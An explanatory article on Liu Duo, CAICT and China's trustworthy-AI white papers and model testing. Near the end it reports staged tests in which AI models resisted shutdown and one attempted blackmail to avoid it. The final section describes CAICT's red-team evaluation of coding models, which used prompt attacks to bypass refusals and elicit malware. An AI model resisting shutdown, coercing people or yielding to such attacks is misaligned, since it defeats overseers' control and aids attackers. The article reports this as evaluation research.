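# Liu Duo, CAICT and trustworthy AI in China

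## Who is Liu Duo, and what does CAICT do?

Liu Duo (刘多, born April 1966) is a Chinese technology official. She was president of the China Academy of Information and Communications Technology (CAICT, 中国信息通信研究院), a research institute under China's Ministry of Industry and Information Technology (MIIT), and later became a vice mayor of Shanghai. CAICT advises the ministry, helps draft technical standards and tests products, and now does all three for artificial intelligence. Much of its AI work concerns "trustworthy AI" (可信人工智能), by which it means AI that is reliable and controllable, transparent and explainable, protective of data, clear about who is responsible, and inclusive.

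CAICT's papers may not reflect Liu's own opinions, even though she ran the institute. How closely they match her views depends partly on when she was in charge, and some of those dates are uncertain.

### From CAICT to Shanghai

Liu is a member of the Communist Party and has master's degrees in science and in management, according to her official profile, *Vice Mayor:Liu Duo* (Shanghai Municipal People's Government). She was president of CAICT by the late 2010s. The dates of her earlier posts are unclear, both at CAICT and at the China Academy of Telecommunication Research (CATR), as the institute was called until the mid-2010s.

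On 5 July 2022, Shanghai appointed Liu to head its leading group for tourism and the committee that runs the Sheshan resort area, replacing Chen Tong. The appointment notice, Shanghai Municipal People's Government's *上海市人民政府关于刘多等同志职务任免的通知* (2022), does not give her rank. Jobs like these normally go with a vice mayor's portfolio, so she had very probably become a vice mayor by then.

Two undated official profiles list different duties for her. One, from the Shanghai Municipal People's Government, lists only science and technology, the environment, and the building of Shanghai's science and innovation centre. It also names her as director of the office promoting that centre and of the administration of Zhangjiang, the city's best-known high-tech park. It omits tourism, which suggests that it predates the July 2022 notice. The other profile adds culture and tourism, data management and the city's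 "digital transformation", and lists the municipal Data Bureau as under her supervision.

Of the Shanghai government work that touched AI, Liu oversaw research and data, while her colleague Chen Jie oversaw industrial policy. The Shanghai Municipal People's Government's *Vice Mayor:Chen Jie* (2023) lists "economy and informatization", and the commission of that name, among Chen's responsibilities. A Shanghai measure to support AI companies is therefore not necessarily Liu's, even if it dates from her time in office.

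She appears to have left the city government by the summer of 2026. Her name is absent from Shanghai Municipal People's Government's *Municipal Government Leaders*, the city's English-language list of its senior officials. The list has no date, but the names on it allow a fairly close estimate:

- He Qing is on it, and he became a vice mayor on 31 March 2026, according to Caixin's *Shanghai Names Ex-Guotai Junan Chairman He Qing as Vice Mayor* (2026).
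- Wu Wei is on it as executive vice mayor. He moved that August to China Investment Corporation, the sovereign wealth fund, as Caixin, a Chinese business news outlet, reported in Caixin's *人事观察｜上海市政府高层再变动 52岁华源再任副市长* (2026).

So the list shows the city government at some point between the end of March and August 2026. Liu was already off it, which means she left before the September reshuffle. On 4 September Zhu Zhongming became acting mayor after Gong Zheng resigned, Wang Huajie became a vice mayor and Xie Dong ceased to be one, according to Shanghai Municipal People's Government's *市十六届人大常委会第三十三次会议决定，朱忠明任上海市副市长、代理市长* (2026). Hua Yuan returned as a vice mayor two weeks later. The announcements do not mention Liu, and it remains unclear when she left and what post, if any, she took next.

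### When did Yu Xiaohui take over?

Liu's successor at CAICT is Yu Xiaohui (余晓晖), a long-serving researcher at the institute. The International Telecommunication Union (ITU), the United Nations agency for telecommunications, described him in a speaker's biography from about 2014, *YU Xiaohui*, as chief engineer of "CATR of MIIT" with more than 23 years in the field. By 2025 he was president, according to the list of speakers in ITU's *AI Standards for Global Impact*.

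Those two entries are about a decade apart, and neither gives the date of the handover. Liu had probably given up the presidency by July 2022, since she could hardly have run an institute in Beijing while serving as vice mayor of Shanghai.

CAICT released its white paper on trustworthy AI on 9 July 2021, almost exactly a year before the Shanghai notice. The available dates do not show whether this was at the end of Liu's presidency or the beginning of Yu's. Calling it "Liu Duo's white paper" would assume that Liu was still president, and that an institute's president writes what the institute publishes.

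### How CAICT works

CAICT is a public institution belonging to MIIT, the ministry that regulates telecommunications and steers much of China's industrial policy. It is neither a ministry department nor an independent think tank like those common in Washington or Brussels. Its researchers supply the ministry with studies, statistics and draft wording. They also publish under the institute's own name, most visibly in research and policy reports called white papers (白皮书).

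Its second line of work is standards. CAICT staff sit on Chinese and international committees that decide how to define and measure a technology. The ITU list that names Yu as president also includes a CAICT researcher and the head of the institute's centre for intellectual property and innovation, along with an MIIT vice minister, Shan Zhongde.

CAICT has long run laboratories that test telecommunications equipment, and companies pay for assessments. It has extended this model to software and AI.

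These activities build on one another. A white paper might propose that AI should be "explainable". CAICT engineers can then help write a standard that lists the requirements for this, and a CAICT laboratory can check a company's product against them for a fee. The testers' findings inform the next paper or the next piece of advice to the ministry. This arrangement helps the people who write the requirements find out whether anyone can meet them. It also gives the institute a financial interest in wider use of its own standards, and a company that has paid for an assessment will want a result it can advertise. These incentives don't show that any particular test is bad, but they are reasons to look at how a test works before relying on the certificate.

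A CAICT white paper has no legal force. Binding rules come from the legislature, the State Council (China's cabinet) and agencies such as MIIT and the Cyberspace Administration of China. White papers matter because they show how people close to MIIT are thinking, and because their vocabulary can pass into standards that purchasers or regulators later adopt. To show that a paper influenced a rule, one has to find its wording or ideas in the rule.

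Another of MIIT's advisers, the China Center for Information Industry Development (CCID), also sits under the ministry. It provides MIIT with research and technical services and coordinates more than twenty organisations, including the China Semiconductor Industry Association. CAICT and CCID both belong to the China AI Safety and Development Association (CnAISDA), a network launched in February 2025 as China's counterpart to the British and American AI safety institutes. Singer, Elmgren and Guest (2025) studied the network for *How Some of China's Top AI Thinkers Built Their Own AI Safety Institute*, using dozens of interviews and hundreds of Chinese-language media and party documents. They found that its main job was to represent China abroad and that it did not appear set up to test advanced models itself. They identified some members that do test them, including CAICT, the Shanghai AI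 Laboratory and the Beijing Academy of Artificial Intelligence.

CAICT is one of a handful of Chinese institutions with a record of evaluating AI for safety, but the government has not made it the national authority. Singer and colleagues think the network structure spares Beijing from choosing one institution over the others, and they see Tsinghua University as the network's centre. They also caution that the quality and nature of the members' evaluations are "sometimes unclear".

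### The industry alliance

A good deal of CAICT's AI work reaches companies through the Artificial Intelligence Industry Alliance (AIIA, 中国人工智能产业发展联盟). CAICT founded it with a group of companies and other institutes in October 2017, a few months after the State Council published its national plan for AI. Several government bodies, including MIIT, guided the project. Members include large technology companies such as Baidu, Huawei and Tencent, as well as universities and research institutes.

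The alliance is an industry body with official backing, much like the associations that CCID coordinates. It cannot regulate, but it can convene companies, circulate voluntary specifications to members, and collect public pledges, as it later did with a set of AI safety commitments. CAICT's staff do much of the organising, so in practice the two are hard to tell apart. They are formally separate, though, and an AIIA document has a different standing from a CAICT one because companies with products to sell contributed to it.

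Liu was president of CAICT, the institute at the centre of AIIA, but it is uncertain which formal office she held in the alliance, or for how long.

### One word for safety and security

The word *anquan* (安全), which covers both "safety" and "security", is central to nearly every document in this field. If a driverless car's cameras miss a pedestrian in heavy rain, that is a safety problem, whereas if someone tampers with a road sign so that the car misreads it, that is a security problem because it involves an attack. A Chinese engineer can call both *anquan* problems.

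The security sense also covers threats to the state and the political order, as well as hacking, which affects what a Chinese "AI *anquan*" test may contain. Singer and colleagues describe evaluations by CAICT and its peers that range from checking for outputs China considers harmful to its national image to testing whether a model could advise someone on making dangerous chemicals. A reader who sees only the English phrase "AI safety evaluation" will probably think of tests like the chemical one and overlook the political ones.

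Translators have to choose between "safety" and "security" for *anquan*, and the choice can shift the emphasis. CnAISDA's Chinese name, 中国人工智能发展与安全研究网络, means roughly "China research network for AI development and *anquan*". The English name reverses the order, putting safety before development, and "security" would have been an equally correct translation. When a title uses *anquan*, as those of CAICT's AI *anquan* papers do, only the contents can show which sense is meant, and often it is both.

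### Whose view is it?

Liu's speeches, and the articles and proposals she signed, are evidence of her views. Papers that CAICT issued under its own name are evidence of CAICT's views, whoever was president at the time. AIIA texts show what the alliance was willing to publish.

Her signed texts also need to be read with care. An official who speaks as head of an institute, or opens a conference as vice mayor, is speaking partly for her employer, and staff may well have drafted the words. Liu probably had more personal choice over the subjects of her proposals to the Chinese People's Political Consultative Conference (CPPCC, 全国政协), the national advisory body whose members submit suggestions to the government. Her speeches still differ from institutional papers because she put her name to them. When the same idea appears in a speech by Liu and in a CAICT report, it shows that she and the institute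 agreed, but not which of them had the idea first.

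## What has Liu Duo said about developing and governing AI?

Liu's readily available statements on AI are few and short. The fullest is a May 2020 television interview about what AI could do for the economy, given while she was president of CAICT. Little more than one sentence, paraphrased by a journalist, is available from her years as vice mayor of Shanghai. Chinese newspapers and conference records may well contain more, so her public position could have been more detailed than these remarks suggest.

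### The 2020 interview

Liu spoke to CGTN, China's state broadcaster for foreign audiences, during the Two Sessions, the annual meetings of the national legislature and the CPPCC in Beijing. Much of the resulting report, *NPC deputy highlights importance of telecom advancements* (Zheng, 2020), is about 5G. China had built almost 200,000 base stations and expected to add 500,000 more by the end of the year. Liu wanted the new networks to help other industries, especially "the real economy, the public health sector" and anything else that affected people's livelihoods. She also argued that building data centres would have a more immediate benefit, because they are capital-intensive and so raise investment directly.

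AI came up as another such technology. Liu said it had "very wide applications" in security, finance and the response to Covid-19. As evidence, she cited some 500 uses that "our AI Development Union", almost certainly AIIA, had gathered during the epidemic. Some involved thermal imaging, which can pick out people with a raised temperature as they walk past a camera. The number shows that companies had plenty to offer, but Zheng reports nothing from Liu on how many of the systems worked or what happened to the data they collected.

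She also predicted that China's AI sector would reach 90 billion yuan that year and could grow by 30%. She did not call for a particular law, subsidy or standard for AI. The closest she came to a policy request was a closing remark, reported in paraphrase, that she and others would promote the sector's "healthy development" and apply new technology in more fields.

Liu came to AI from telecommunications, which may explain why she discussed it this way. According to her official biography, ITU's *Liu Duo*, she became president of CAICT in 2016. Her listed fields of study include telecoms networks, cloud computing, big data, the industrial internet (connecting factory machines and supply chains) and network and information security, but not AI. At the time she also chaired an industrial internet alliance, and she had earlier chaired an ITU initiative on standards for connected devices.

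### Her proposals, and other people's

There is some doubt about which national body Liu sat on in 2020. CGTN called her a deputy to the National People's Congress (NPC), China's legislature, rather than a member of the CPPCC. The State Council's English-language website carried the same report, so it does not independently confirm the title. She may have belonged to the CPPCC at another time.

A CPPCC member can submit a proposal (提案) alone. A formal motion (议案) in the NPC needs the backing of a whole delegation or at least thirty deputies, so it would be weaker evidence of Liu's personal priorities. A single NPC deputy can still submit a less formal suggestion (建议). Zheng mentions that delegates had submitted more proposals on the sector that year, but doesn't attribute any to Liu. Neither the text of an AI proposal by her nor an official reply to one is readily available.

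Other people's submissions show what it was possible to say about AI at these meetings. China Trade News (2021) described two from the following March:

- Liu Qingfeng, an NPC deputy and chairman of the speech-recognition company iFlytek, wrote in a motion that AI would enter every industry within five to ten years, as water and electricity had.
- The central committee of the China Association for Promoting Democracy, one of the minor parties represented in the CPPCC, submitted a proposal on the "healthy development" of the AI industry. It warned that data security and privacy could become a bottleneck. Existing law offered too little guidance, it argued, and the huge datasets gathered for AI often became companies' private property, with no good way for users to defend their rights. Its example was driver-assistance software, which needs large amounts of real-world data to improve.

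Liu's 2020 remarks are much closer to the iFlytek motion. The minor party's proposal shows that a participant could raise AI's risks at the Two Sessions while still supporting the industry.

### What she said as vice mayor

In July 2023 Shanghai held its annual World Artificial Intelligence Conference (WAIC), partly on the West Bund, a riverside district the city was developing as an AI centre. Liu "emphasized the city's commitment" to independent innovation, a global innovation hub and world-class industrial clusters, according to City News Service's *WAIC shines spotlight on West Bund as AI highland* (2023). "Independent innovation" is the official term for developing technology at home and relying less on foreign suppliers. It evidently allowed for foreign partners, since a local official told a Microsoft forum at the conference that working with companies like Microsoft China would strengthen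 the district.

This is a standard list of Shanghai's economic goals, and little of it is specific to AI. The paraphrase doesn't mention safety or regulation, but it is too short to show that Liu left them out of her remarks.

Her other available speech from this period, given at the first Shanghai Science Communication Conference in August 2022, is about science more generally. She said that citizens' scientific literacy mattered increasingly to a city's competitiveness, and promised to make Shanghai a better-known centre for science and technology. Her examples of the city's scientific past include the mass production of penicillin and the synthesis of bovine insulin, according to the Science and Technology Commission of Shanghai Municipality's *Liu Duo* (2022).

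The record may be thin partly because Chen Jie, the vice mayor in charge of industrial policy, often spoke for the city on AI. Chen gave the press briefing on preparations for the 2024 conference alongside officials from the foreign ministry, MIIT and the city's economy and informatization commission (Information Office of Shanghai Municipality, 2024). By then the event included a high-level meeting on global AI governance, so Chen was presenting its diplomatic side as well as its commercial one. Chen gave a similar briefing in July 2026, as Tang (2026) reported in *超300款产品全球首发！2026世界人工智能大会即将在上海举行*, although Liu had probably left the city government by then.

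### Was the 90 billion yuan forecast right?

Liu's forecast is the only claim in the interview that can be roughly checked against later figures. Liu expected the industry to grow by 30% to 90 billion yuan in 2020, which implies it was worth about 69 billion in 2019. The following March, China Trade News published an estimate by the consultancy iiMedia that China's core AI industry was worth more than 150 billion yuan in 2020. Taken at face value, that estimate makes Liu's forecast at least 40% too low.

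It is more likely that Liu and iiMedia were counting different things than that she was so far off. For her starting figure and iiMedia's result both to be right using the same definition, the industry would have had to more than double in one year, during lockdowns.

A "core" AI figure is meant to cover sales of AI products and services. It leaves out most of the revenue of, say, a carmaker that uses AI in its factories. The boundary is hard to draw. If a company sells a security camera with built-in face recognition, a statistician could count the whole price, only the software, or nothing. Zheng does not say what Liu's 90 billion covered or whether the number came from CAICT's own research.

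iiMedia estimated the core AI industry at "more than 150 billion" yuan in 2020 and forecast "more than 400 billion" for 2025. The State Council's 2017 plan for AI had set the same figures as targets for those years. This may be a coincidence, but it is a reason to doubt that iiMedia had measured the industry independently, and the comparison can't show whether Liu was right.

The plan implied growth of about 22% a year, from 150 billion to 400 billion over five years. Liu's forecast of 30% was more optimistic, though it covered only one year.

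CAICT's regular reports on AI cover more than market size. The institute's review of 2025, *人工智能产业发展研究报告(2025 年)* (2026), surveys technology, applications, and "ecosystem and governance". Its preface describes better foundation models, AI agents that carry out tasks, and competition over computing centres whose power is measured in gigawatts. It also reports that developers have begun to put the quality of training data ahead of its quantity, and that international competition over AI standards is growing.

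The main theme of that preface is that AI is gradually moving from being "capable" (有能力) to being "useful" (有用处). This is slightly at odds with Liu's claim, more than five years earlier, that AI already had very wide applications. She was talking about technologies like thermal cameras, while the 2026 report is largely about large models and agents. Still, the tension suggests that a long list of applications may not prove that an industry has become useful.

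### Did she see safety as a limit on growth?

In her available remarks, Liu doesn't treat safety as a limit on AI's growth. In the 2020 interview she mentions security once, alongside finance, as a field in which people use AI. She was describing a market for AI companies, probably surveillance and access control, rather than the safety or security of AI itself.

The best evidence that Liu saw safety as a condition for growth is the phrase "healthy development", but this is a stock phrase in Chinese policy writing, and in her case it comes from a journalist's paraphrase that mentions no safety measure. She may have meant something similar to the minor party's 2021 proposal, which paired the phrase with a demand for better data protection, on the grounds that the industry would run into trouble without it.

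Her silence on risk is weak evidence too. This was a short item for foreign viewers, recorded when the obvious question was how technology could help with the epidemic and the economy. She knew the subject, having worked on network security and been president of CAICT when it published a paper on AI security in 2018.

CAICT's own position is clearer, at least by 2026. The preface to its industry report treats safety governance as one part of building the industry, alongside open-source software, standards and benchmark tests. The report came out long after Liu had left the institute, and none of her available remarks go as far.

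## What did CAICT mean by AI security and trustworthy AI?

CAICT has organised its work on AI risk around two ideas. The first is AI *anquan*, the subject of a 2018 white paper whose title is translated as "AI security". The term covers both the dangers of AI and the use of AI to protect networks, the public and the state. The second is trustworthy AI, the subject of a 2021 white paper, and it concerns the qualities an AI product should have. The language of trustworthy AI is much closer to what European and American institutions were using at the time, but CAICT kept using the language of *anquan* as well.

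### The 2018 framework

CAICT's security research institute published the *AI Security White Paper* on 18 September 2018, according to the reference list of *人工智能安全*, a Chinese book on AI security. DigiChina, a translation project hosted at Stanford University, published the white paper's framework and recommendations in English as *Key Chinese Think Tank's "AI Security White Paper" (Excerpts)* (2019).

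The project team divided AI security into risks, applications and management. It named six kinds of risk:

- **Network:** flaws and back doors in infrastructure or in the software used to build models, and attacks that use AI.
- **Data:** biased training data, tampering, and leaks of private information.
- **Algorithm:** faulty design, and "black box" systems whose decisions nobody can explain.
- **Information:** harmful content that AI helps to spread or that smart products carry.
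- **Society:** structural unemployment, ethical harm and physical injury.
- **Nation:** threats to the military and to the political system, including through AI's effect on public opinion.

The team reasoned that as AI spread through the economy, failures of the first four kinds would affect society and politics more directly. That is sensible, but it uses one word for problems as different as a back door, which an engineer can patch, and unemployment, which needs an education and labour policy. For unemployment, CAICT proposed that universities cut or even abolish places in subjects that prepare students for jobs AI could take over.

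The management part had six elements: law, standards, technical monitoring, security assessment, trained staff and a "controllable ecology". This last phrase mostly meant reducing China's dependence on foreign technology, so a shortage of domestic chips was a security problem too. CAICT described the country's AI industry as an inverted triangle, with many applications built on a small foundation, and called for research on sensors, chips and basic algorithms to end what it called a "stranglehold".

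Other recommendations were similar to EU policy. CAICT wanted a single law on personal information that drew on the EU's General Data Protection Regulation, and clearer rules on who is liable when an AI product causes harm. It also suggested trying out supervision in a few fields first, such as self-driving cars and recommendation systems.

### Censorship as a security use

The 2018 framework lists six uses of AI for security. Four are fairly conventional: defending networks, managing data, improving physical security systems and controlling financial risk. The other two are "information censorship" and "public opinion monitoring".

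CAICT's case for censorship was largely practical. It argued that there was too much harmful material online for people to check alone, so software should help them review it quickly. It also argued that monitoring public opinion would improve "social governance" and protect national security. This second argument follows from its list of risks, because if someone can use AI to turn public opinion against the political system, monitoring that opinion is a form of defence.

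CAICT's follow-up white paper on data security, *人工智能数据安全白皮书* (2019), reported that Baidu's system dealt with 14.54 billion harmful items in the first half of 2018, of which about 51% were pornographic and 17% concerned gambling. CAICT also cited a British Home Office tool for finding terrorist propaganda, so China was not alone in automating the detection of harmful content.

The objection is that the state decides what counts as harmful. Software that can find gambling adverts can also be trained to find complaints about officials. AI harms people when it gets their lawful posts removed or leads the authorities to start watching them because of those posts, yet none of the six risk definitions mentions this. The definitions treat privacy as something that leaks can damage, so better state monitoring counts only as a gain in security. CAICT's argument from volume works reasonably well for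 pornography and gambling, but it does little to justify monitoring opinion, which involves watching people who may have broken no law.

CAICT also wanted to manage public reaction to AI itself. It recommended steering public discussion after accidents caused by self-driving cars or robots, to "reduce social anxiety" and keep the social environment relaxed for the industry. But public anxiety after an accident can be useful because it puts pressure on a company to fix its product.

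The institute has a stake in this technology. By 2019 it had trained its own system to detect illegal content such as pornography and terrorist material, and it reported accuracy above 97% and a speed 110 times that of conventional methods. The accuracy figure does not show how many lawful posts the system flags by mistake. Wrongly flagging 1% of a million lawful posts would affect 10,000 posts.

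### The 2019 data paper

The 2019 paper kept the three-part structure and applied it to data. It is a useful link to the later work on trustworthy AI because it describes specific ways systems fail. In one case, an American company's credit-scoring system wrongly judged immigrants with poor English to be bad credit risks. CAICT warned of a similar problem in China, where internet data mostly reflected young and middle-aged adults in richer regions and missed the old, the poor and people in remote areas.

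CAICT acknowledged that in practice China had concentrated on using AI for security, while research on preventing AI's own data risks lagged behind. The paper cited the European Commission's ethics guidelines for trustworthy AI, published in April 2019, two years before CAICT's own paper on trustworthy AI.

### Five properties

CAICT wrote the 2021 white paper with JD Explore Academy, a research unit of the e-commerce company JD, and released it at WAIC that July. It is unclear whether Liu was still president then.

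The preface to CAICT and JD Explore Academy's *White Paper on Trustworthy Artificial Intelligence* (2021) supports the idea by first quoting Xi Jinping, who told a Politburo study session in October 2018 that AI must be secure, reliable and controllable. It then cites the AI principles the G20 adopted in June 2019, along with EU and US policy, as evidence of a "global consensus".

The five properties are easier to grasp with a particular product in mind, such as a bank's system for deciding on loans:

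- **Reliable and controllable:** similar applications get similar results, and staff can overrule or switch off the system.
- **Transparent and explainable:** an applicant who is refused can find out why.
- **Protective of data:** the bank guards the financial records it used to build the system.
- **Clear about responsibility:** somebody answers for a wrongful refusal.
- **Diverse and inclusive:** the system works properly for different groups of people.

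Engineers can work directly on some of these. Tao Dacheng, who directed JD Explore Academy, picked out stability, explainability, privacy and fairness, and said the first task was to find suitable ways to measure them, as He Wei reported in *More responsible, trustworthy technology called for* (2021). Tao didn't list responsibility, which is understandable because no algorithm can decide who should pay compensation.

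### Stability and explainability

A stable system does not change its answer because of a small or irrelevant change in its input. The 2019 paper gives two examples of failure. Researchers in Leuven found that a printed pattern could hide a person from an AI surveillance camera, and a Tesla on Autopilot failed to recognise a white lorry against a bright sky in a fatal accident. The two systems had a similar weakness, although only the first case involved an attack.

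One common defence is adversarial training, in which developers create inputs designed to fool the model, label them correctly and train the model on them. This helps more against the kinds of attack the developers anticipated than against new ones. It would not have saved the Tesla driver unless they had already thought to include white lorries in the training.

To make a system explainable, developers can either use a model simple enough to read, such as a short scoring table, or build a complex model and add a tool that estimates which inputs mattered. A bank might find that an applicant would have got the loan with an income 10% higher. That is useful to the applicant, but it explains only one decision, and the bank may learn little from it about how the model works overall.

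This property has become harder to achieve since 2021. CAICT's *人工智能安全治理研究报告* (2026), which builds partly on the 2021 white paper, says the "black box" problem is getting worse. When a model has hundreds of billions of parameters (its adjustable numbers), developers struggle to trace a bad answer to its cause.

### Federated learning and differential privacy

CAICT and JD Explore Academy recommended wider use of two privacy techniques, federated learning and differential privacy, according to the summary published with the English translation.

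Federated learning lets several organisations train a model together without pooling their raw data. Suppose three banks want a better fraud detector:

1. A central server sends each bank the same starting model.
2. Each bank trains it on its own customers' records.
3. The banks send back the changes to the model and keep the records.
4. The server averages the changes, usually giving more weight to banks with more data, and sends out the improved model for another round.

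This removes the need for one large database that a thief could copy. But the changes can still reveal something about the records behind them, and a dishonest participant can send back harmful changes. If all three banks hold biased records, the shared model will probably be biased too.

Differential privacy limits how much anyone can learn about one person from a result. The method adds carefully measured random noise, so that the result would be almost equally likely with or without that person's data. Formally, a randomised procedure $M$ is $\varepsilon$-differentially private if, for any two datasets $D$ and $D'$ that differ in one person's record, and any set of possible results $S$:

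$$\Pr[M(D)\in S] \le e^{\varepsilon}\,\Pr[M(D')\in S]$$

The number $\varepsilon$ (epsilon) sets the strength of the protection, and a smaller value gives stronger protection. When developers train large models, they usually limit how much any one record can change the model and add noise to each update. They also accept a slightly weaker guarantee that allows a small probability of failure, written $\delta$.

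Differential privacy protects against membership inference, an attack that CAICT described in 2019. The attacker uses a model's outputs to work out whether a particular person's record was in its training data. If that record came from a clinic for a particular disease, membership alone reveals the diagnosis. If an attacker starts out thinking the chance is 50%, the result can raise that to at most about 52% with $\varepsilon = 0.1$ and about 73% with $\varepsilon = 1$. With $\varepsilon = 5$ the limit is over 99%, which is almost no protection. A company that advertises "differential privacy" without giving its $\varepsilon$ has therefore told its customers very little about how well their data is protected.

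Even with a small $\varepsilon$, a model can reveal, for example, that people in a certain district tend to default on loans, and a bank can use that against someone whose data it never held. More noise also makes the model less accurate, often most of all for small groups.

The summary recommends both methods as ways to help AI systems withstand cyberattacks. They help against attacks that aim to steal personal data, but neither was designed to stop a printed pattern from fooling a camera.

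### Is this loan model fair?

In an invented example, a loan model approves 60 of 100 applicants in group A and 45 of 100 in group B. By one measure of fairness, equal approval rates, the model is unfair to group B.

Now suppose we also know who would have repaid. In group A, 70 of the 100 applicants would have repaid, and the model approved 56 of them, plus 4 who would have defaulted. In group B, 50 would have repaid, and the model approved 40 of them, plus 5 who would have defaulted.

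| Measure | Group A | Group B | Which group does better? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Share of all applicants approved | 60% | 45% | A |
| Share of good payers approved | 56 of 70 (80%) | 40 of 50 (80%) | Neither |
| Share of approved applicants who repay | 56 of 60 (93%) | 40 of 45 (89%) | B, slightly |

The model is fair by the second measure, because a person who would repay has the same chance of approval in either group. The bank is slightly more generous to group B by the third measure, because it has accepted a higher default rate there.

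The bank would have to approve 15 more people in group B to equalise approval rates without turning away anyone in group A. Only 10 of the people it refused in group B would repay, so at least 5 of the new loans would go bad.

The second measure is also hard to apply, because a bank rarely finds out whether the people it refused would have repaid, so it has to estimate how many would have. And if group B is poorer because banks refused its members loans in the past, treating today's good payers equally may not seem fair enough. Tao was right to call for measurement, but before an engineer can test for "fairness", somebody has to choose a measure and defend the choice, which is the harder part here.

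### Companies, law and insurance

In 2018 CAICT asked companies to collect data lawfully and discipline themselves, under closer government supervision. The 2021 preface calls for more detailed work to turn principles into technologies, products and applications, and describes this as an urgent task for industry. The large company that co-authored the paper probably helped make the proposals practical, but it also had AI products of its own while helping to define which products were trustworthy.

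The white paper proposed more legislation on trustworthy AI, along with commercial AI insurance. A company would pay a premium, and the insurer would compensate people harmed by the company's system. If insurers charged more for risky systems, companies would have a reason to make them safer.

Pricing this insurance would be difficult because insurers had few past claims to go on, and one faulty model sold to a thousand firms could fail in all of them on the same day. Insurers would also need to know whether the developer, the seller or the user is liable. CAICT had complained in 2018 that Chinese law did not make this clear, so legislation would probably have to come before the insurance.

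### How outsiders read the 2021 paper

Policy trackers classify the white paper differently. Digital Policy Alert's *Published White Paper on Trustworthy Artificial Intelligence* lists it as a "design requirement" adopted by China's central government. The entry in the OECD's database of AI policies, *White Paper on Trustworthy AI* (2025), correctly describes it as non-binding.

Matt Sheehan gave the fullest early reading in English in *Beijing's Approach to Trustworthy AI Isn't So Dissimilar from the World's* (MacroPolo, 2021). He found that the five properties matched a framework by the consulting firm Deloitte almost exactly and were close to the OECD's definition. He took this as a sign that Chinese policymakers followed foreign debates and absorbed ideas from them. He also thought CAICT's emphasis on testing was promising, though he expected the first tests to be crude.

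Sheehan doubted that this influence would curb many of the worst human rights violations involving AI. The five properties suggest why, since they concern how well a system works and who is accountable for it, and have little to do with what it is used for. A face-recognition system could be reliable, explainable, secure with its data and equally accurate for every ethnic group, and the police could still use it to track dissidents. The most objectionable uses of AI in the 2018 framework could therefore satisfy the 2021 one.

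CAICT kept using both sets of ideas. Its security institute issued an AI security framework in December 2020, and CAICT's *Artificial Intelligence White Paper* (2022) covered trustworthiness and safety together under governance.

### From promoting general intelligence to urging caution

The two white papers differ most clearly on artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that can do a wide range of tasks about as well as people. In 2018 CAICT wanted international research to "promote a move from specialized intelligence toward general intelligence". In 2021 CAICT and JD Explore Academy recommended a cautious approach to AGI research.

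The earlier line comes in a passage about the weaknesses of deep learning, such as poor robustness and unexplainable decisions. CAICT hoped that new methods, including "brain-like learning", would fix these problems and also make AI more general. On that view, progress toward general intelligence was partly a safety measure. By 2021, CAICT saw research toward general intelligence as something that itself required caution.

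This looks like a real change, but it may not be a change of mind. CAICT's security institute produced the first paper, and the second had a corporate co-author, so different people may have held different views. People can also be cautious and still want AGI eventually.

By January 2026 CAICT was describing the danger much more specifically. Its safety governance report cites two staged tests by foreign researchers. In one, run by Palisade Research, an American group that studies dangerous AI behaviour, OpenAI's o3 model resisted being shut down in 7 of 100 trials despite an explicit instruction to allow it. In the other, Anthropic's Claude Opus 4 tried blackmail in 84% of runs to avoid being shut down. CAICT also warns in the report that superintelligence, AI far more capable than people, would bring enormous risks, and concedes that its own understanding of AI safety is limited because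 it rests on today's technology.

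## How is trustworthy AI tested, and have the tests kept up with large models?

CAICT runs voluntary tests of AI products against standards it often helped to write, and participating companies receive a certificate. Since 2024, many new tests have covered large models, the general-purpose systems behind chatbots and coding assistants. These tests are most thorough on harmful content, factual errors and code that could be used in a cyberattack. CAICT has published much less on loss of control, or on whether a model could help someone make a biological or chemical weapon.

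### From standard to certificate

A specification from AIIA, the industry alliance that CAICT helps run, can reach companies outside the alliance when another body bases a standard on it. AIIA had a method for evaluating large pretrained models in 2022. The Internet Society of China, an industry association, later published a standard on the same subject, *人工智能 大规模预训练模型总体技术要求及评估方法* (2024), which lists the AIIA method among the documents it relies on.

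Two committees, one belonging to the China Communications Standards Association and the other to MIIT, do much of the work on industry standards for AI. They divide the subjects and coordinate their early reviews of drafts, according to SESEC, a European project that follows Chinese standards. CAICT is leading an industry standard on how companies manage AI risk. It covers a company's organisation and procedures, so a company could probably meet it even if its model did badly in tests.

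Companies register for the tests themselves. The 2026 round covers coding models, AI smartphones, platforms for developing models, and AI agents that automate security work. CAICT planned to test the products in June and July, then issue certificates and publicise results, according to *CAICT launches 2026 AI Safety Evaluations* (2026) in ChinAI, a newsletter by Jeffrey Ding, a political scientist at George Washington University.

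Other CAICT assessments have little to do with safety. For example, CAICT has opened a "first batch" of assessments for AI marketing and customer service platforms, citing government policies to spread the use of AI. Buyers therefore need to check which test a CAICT certificate came from.

Little of this clearly began under Liu Duo. AIIA dates from her presidency, but CAICT launched its "Trustworthy AI" evaluation system on 1 September 2022, about two months after Shanghai's records show her as a city official. The system covered product capability, application maturity and risk control, according to a summary of *How the World AI Conference Shaped the Future of Trustworthy AI*, a post by the phone maker OPPO's security lab, Amber Lab. CAICT may have run smaller assessments before then. The tests and pledges for large models all came later.

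### Testing fifteen coding models

In July 2025 CAICT released ratings of 15 open-source models that write code: nine from Alibaba's Qwen family, four from Zhipu (now Z.ai) and two from DeepSeek. It published the full results that November.

CAICT builds its test items for coding models from real open-source projects. Its staff turn pieces of code into risky samples, then add prompt attacks, which are worded to get around a model's refusals. According to CAICT's safety governance report, the test set has more than 15,000 items, covering nine programming languages, 14 basic functions and 13 attack methods.

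The evaluation had three kinds of task. The results below come from AI Safety in China, a newsletter by the Beijing-based organisation Concordia AI. The examples are invented.

| Task | Example | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Text to code | "Write a program that steals saved passwords" | Non-experts got working attack code in 32.7% of attempts, and 9.5% of outputs could do real harm without any changes |
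| Code to code | Rewriting a backup tool so that it locks files for ransom | Models resisted 53.7% of the time |
| Code to text | Explaining what a piece of code does | Some errors, but less potential for misuse |

Models refused the more advanced prompt attacks less than 40% of the time. CAICT rated the overall risk as "controllable" for one model, low for three, medium for nine and high for two.

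CAICT kept most of the results anonymous, but the totals imply that at least five of Alibaba's nine models were medium or high risk. Eleven of the 15 models were in those categories, and only six of the 15 came from DeepSeek and Zhipu.

These scores mainly measure how readily a model helps an attacker, not how useful that help would be. A strong model that refuses nine requests in ten may be more dangerous than a weak one that refuses none, because an attacker can keep rephrasing a refused request. Refusals also give limited protection in an open model, since anyone who downloads it can retrain it to stop refusing.

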